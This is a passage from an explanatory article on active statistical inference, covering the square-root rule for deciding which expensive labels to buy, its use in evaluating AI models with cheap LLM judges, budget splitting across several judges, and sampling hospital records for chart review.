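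A plain average of the bought labels would give too much weight to cases whose labels were more likely to be bought, just as the scanned patients in the last section included too many severe cases. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces the weighting that corrects this to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, and the addition of predictions to work by Cassel and colleagues in 1976. The version in which every label has the same probability of being bought is now called prediction-powered inference.

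### The square-root rule

Each entry in the average equals H + (H − G)(ξ/s(X) − 1). The second part averages zero whatever H is, and ξ/s(X) has variance 1/s(X) − 1. Let q(x) be the average of (H − G)² among cases with cheap signals x, which is the conditional mean-squared error of G as a forecast of H. The expected squared error of the estimate is then

( Var(H) − E(q(X)) + E( q(X)/s(X) ) ) / n

Only the last term depends on where the buyer buys. If a label costs c(x) and average spending per case is b, the buyer wants to minimise E(q/s) while keeping E(cs) at b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

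E( q/s ) × E( cs ) ≥ ( E( √(qc) ) )²

with equality when s(x) is proportional to √( q(x)/c(x) ). This is the best rule as long as it never calls for a probability above 1. With equal costs, a case whose typical gap is three times as large should get three times the probability. If labels for those cases cost four times as much, the ratio falls to 1.5.

Suppose cases fall into two equal groups with conditional errors of 0.09 and 0.01, all labels cost the same, and the buyer can label 20% of cases. The square roots of the errors, 0.3 and 0.1, average 0.2, which matches the budget, so they are the best labeling probabilities for the two groups.

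| Buying rule | Probability, group A | Probability, group B | Correction's error term, E(q/s) | Error left if predicting each case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.040 |
| Square-root rule | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Nearly everything in group A | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.032 |

The square-root rule lowers the correction's error term from 0.25 to 0.20. Equivalently, it could match the error term of equal buying by labelling 16% of cases instead of 20%.

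The last column shows why estimating an average differs from predicting each case. In prediction, a label removes the error only in its own case, so the budget should go to the cases with the largest gain per unit of cost, as in the earlier threshold rule. For an average, a label also represents similar unlabelled cases, and the first few labels in a group matter most. A buyer who never labels group B can't detect a bias there. If G is always 0.1 too high in group B, the estimated average will be 0.05 too high however many labels the buyer collects in group A.

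Targeting often contributes less of the benefit than the cheap ratings do. Suppose the buyer has 1,000 cases, 200 labels and yes-or-no ratings that are half yes, so Var(H) = 0.25. Averaging 200 random labels gives a standard error of about 0.035. Adding the cheap ratings lowers it to 0.021 with equal probabilities and to 0.020 with the square-root rule. Zrnic and Candès report savings of over 80% of the labels in some experiments, but that figure compares their method with one that uses no predictions.

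An inaccurate cheap rater can increase the variance of the estimate, though it doesn't bias it. When every item is equally likely to get label H, G helps only if its mean-squared error is below Var(H), the mean-squared error of always guessing the average. The estimate stays unbiased if G is multiplied by any fixed number, so a buyer can limit the added variance by choosing the multiplier that minimises the estimate's error.

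### Choosing how many cases to rate

The calculation above takes the number of cases as given. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, also choose how many cases to give a cheap rating. Buying fewer expensive ratings leaves money to rate more cases cheaply, but makes the correction noisier. If a cheap rating costs c_G and an expensive one costs c_H, the best fixed buying rate is

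√( (c_G / c_H) × E(q) / (Var(H) − E(q)) )

If E(q) is at least c_H/(c_H + c_G) times Var(H), the cheap rater isn't worth using, and the buyer should buy H every time.

In the two-group example, suppose the cheap rating costs a hundredth as much as the expensive one. The best fixed rate for buying the expensive rating is √(0.01 × 0.05/0.20), or 5%. The buyer then needs 29% of the money that expensive ratings alone would need for the same accuracy. The square-root rule sets the probabilities for the two groups at about 6.7% and 2.2%, which lowers the money needed to 24%. When the formula gives some cases a probability above 1, the best policy always buys the expensive rating in the cases with the largest expected gaps and applies the square-root rule to the rest.

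This assumes an unlimited supply of cases. A company with only 500 recorded conversations can't save money by rating 5,000 of them cheaply.

### Tests on AI evaluations

Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 would beat another AI model, Claude 2.1, in 1,073 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The expensive rating was the majority verdict of ten calls to Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a win probability from the much smaller Gemma-3 4B. The study therefore measured savings in reproducing Gemini's verdicts, not human ones.

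To estimate q(x), they used G(1 − G), which is the exact conditional error if H is yes or no and G is the true probability of yes. They set the other quantities in the formulas using comparisons between other pairs of models. For a root-mean-squared error of 0.05, the square-root policy needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would need. The figure was about 50% on a sample they built from the quarters of cases where Gemma was most and least certain. Targeting beat a fixed rate more clearly on that sample because the cases differed more in difficulty.

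At this accuracy, the policy saved little in absolute terms. A rating between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so 100 expensive ratings would always have been enough, and the policy saved the cost of at most about 60 of them.

When no related data exist, Angelopoulos and colleagues buy H for the first 200 cases and estimate everything from those. These labels also count towards the final average. But 200 labels bring the error down to 0.035 or less, so this approach can only help a buyer who wants more accuracy than that. In tests that started this way, both policies still beat buying H for every case. Targeting added little to a fixed rate on the full Chatbot Arena sample, on judging whether a document supports an answer, and on measuring an image classifier's accuracy. Neither policy helped much on ratings of summaries, because the cheap rater was so weak.

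In several of these tests, an ideal policy that used the actual gap between H and G in each case did much better. Angelopoulos and colleagues take this as a reason to work on better uncertainty estimates. However, no buyer could know that gap before paying for H, so even perfect estimates of q(x) would achieve only part of that improvement.

### Dividing a budget among several judges

In *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study a buyer who can ask several language models to score each answer, as often as the budget allows. The buyer wants an accurate score for every answer, not only the overall average. Each model has a known price, and its scores vary around the true score by an unknown amount that depends on the model and the answer.

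If each score from a judge costs c and has variance v, spending b buys b/c scores, whose average has variance cv/b. The best judge for an answer is therefore the one with the lowest cv. A judge with price 1 and variance 0.04 is better than one with price 5 and variance 0.01. With 20 to spend, the first gives a variance of 0.0020 and the second 0.0025, and splitting the money equally gives 0.0022. Lee and colleagues assume that the judges are unbiased and their errors independent, so one judge per answer is always enough. In the earlier work on buying model outputs as predictors, by contrast, models with errors that cancelled were best in combination.

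The best way to split the budget between answers depends on how the buyer measures error. To minimize total squared error, the buyer spends on each answer in proportion to √(cv), which buys a number of scores proportional to √(v/c), the square-root rule again. To minimize the largest error, the buyer spends in proportion to cv. For two answers with cv of 0.09 and 0.01, the first rule splits the money 3 to 1 and the second 9 to 1. Lee and colleagues describe their problem as an extension of a 1934 result by Jerzy Neyman, who showed how to divide a survey sample among groups with known variances.

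To estimate the variances, their method first has every judge score every answer the same number of times. It then adds a safety margin to each estimated standard deviation before dividing the rest of the budget. Without the margin, a judge that happened to give the same score a few times in a row would seem perfectly reliable. Lee and colleagues prove that, for a large enough budget, the error approaches that of a buyer who knew the variances from the start.

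Shrinking the margin may take a very large budget. With 100 answers, three judges, scores between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the margin is still 0.45 after every judge has scored every answer 100 times. No standard deviation on that scale can exceed 0.5, so the margin hides most of the differences between judges. This may explain why a variant without the margin did as well or better in the experiments, even though its theory assumes normally distributed scores.

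The synthetic experiment had 1,000 answers and ten judges, and its smallest budget could buy about 1,000 scores from each judge on each answer. The second experiment reused scores from Llama-3-8B, GPT-4 and Qwen on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated AI responses, with budgets of 2,000 to 50,000 scores. In both experiments, the method beat an equal division of the budget and approached the ideal division as the budget grew. But the HelpSteer2 experiment kept only answers on which the three judges' most common scores agreed, and it gave all judges the same price. It therefore provides little evidence about judges that disagree systematically, or about whether an expensive judge is worth its price.

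More scores can't remove a bias that all the judges share. Repeating a question can be useless too, because a model set to give its most likely answer may return the same score every time. A buyer who suspects bias needs some trusted labels and a correction like the one above. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) combines several cheap raters with trusted labels, using a fixed plan that never exceeds the budget. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) chooses the raters case by case and lets the probability of buying a label depend on which raters it has used.

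### Choosing which health records to review

A square-root rule also appears when the labels will train a model. *Surrogate-assisted optimal sampling for risk prediction under measurement constraints* (Park and Lee, 2026) considers hospital records in which a diagnosis code confirms a disease, but many patients with the disease have no code. The code is a surrogate for the true outcome. An expert can settle an uncoded case by reading the chart, and the hospital can pay for only C reviews on average.

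Park and Lee fit the model with each reviewed patient weighted by 1/s. They choose the probabilities s to minimise the sum of a/s over the uncoded patients, where a measures how much a patient contributes to the model's expected logarithmic loss. The best probabilities are therefore proportional to √a. In logistic regression, a is large when the patient's risk is close to 50% and their characteristics are unusual. Computing a requires a rough version of the model, which Park and Lee fit to a small random pilot sample.

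The test of the method used 767 intensive-care admissions, of which 30.7% involved depression. Only 24.4% of those had a depression code. The table gives the average total loss over 1,000 repetitions; using every label gave 362.5.

| Reviews, excluding the pilot | Square-root sampling | Random sampling | Earlier method based on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 416.8 | 517.2 | 895.8 |
| 200 | 382.8 | 413.9 | 422.7 |
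| 300 | 372.5 | 383.5 | 385.1 |
| 400 | 367.3 | 371.4 | 373.1 |

The advantage disappears if the hospital has to pay for the pilot, which used another 100 records. Square-root sampling with 100 reviews plus the pilot costs about as much as random sampling with 200 reviews, and their losses are nearly equal, at 416.8 and 413.9 respectively. The next two comparisons are just as close. Park and Lee suggest adding the pilot data to the final training data, which should help, but they haven't worked out the theory.

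The method also ranked patients by risk no better than random sampling did with 100 reviews. Its advantage was in the predicted probabilities, and part of that advantage may come from the weighting, because a model fitted without weights to every coded patient and only some of the others will overstate the risk. A second test, on 3,425 stroke records with no surrogate, avoids this problem. With 200 labels, square-root sampling had a loss of 731, compared with 964 for random sampling. However, square-root sampling also used a pilot of 300, and random sampling with 400 labels had a loss of 614.

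Park and Lee also simulated codes that were wrong for about 20% of coded patients. With 200 reviews, their method's loss hardly changed (from 1,144 to 1,145), while random sampling's loss rose from 1,446 to 3,408. The weights give the reviewed patients more influence, so the false codes do less harm.

### When the estimated errors are wrong

Wrong estimates of q(x) make the estimated average noisier but don't bias it, because the correction uses the probabilities with which the buyer actually bought labels. Underestimating the error does the most harm, since the buyer then rarely checks cases that are often wrong and gives each gap found there a very large weight.

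Overconfident raters cause this. Suppose a cheap rater gives a probability of 0.99 to answers that people accept only 90% of the time. G(1 − G) is about 0.01, but the true conditional error is about 0.1, so the buyer checks these answers about a third as often as the rule requires. In the two-group example, if group B's true error is 0.09 instead of 0.01, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 give a correction term of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for equal probabilities.

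Zrnic and Candès reduce this risk by mixing the square-root probabilities with equal ones. In the example, an even mixture gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.15. The correction term is then 0.48 if group B's error is really 0.09. If the original estimates were right, it is 0.213 instead of 0.20. For numerical ratings, they also train a second model to predict the size of the gap between H and G, preferably on past cases that weren't used to train the rater.

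Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose the mixture from data. They estimate the conditional errors from an initial batch of labels, which counts towards the budget, then pick the mixture with the lowest error under the worst mistake in those estimates that they allow for. In a survey about Joe Biden's political messaging after the 2020 election, a model trained on little data had poor uncertainty estimates. Targeting did worse than equal probabilities there, and the mixture did better than both. When GPT-4o labelled texts for political bias, politeness and misinformation, and its stated confidence guided which labels to buy, the mixture was essentially never worse than either method.

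In the survey, all three methods' 90% confidence intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. The theory behind these intervals and the guarantee that the mixture is never worse both hold for large samples in which no single case dominates. Very small buying probabilities can let one case dominate. The mixture's protection also depends on how large a mistake the buyer allows for, and Li and colleagues warn that a poor choice can leave the probabilities too close to equal or too unequal.
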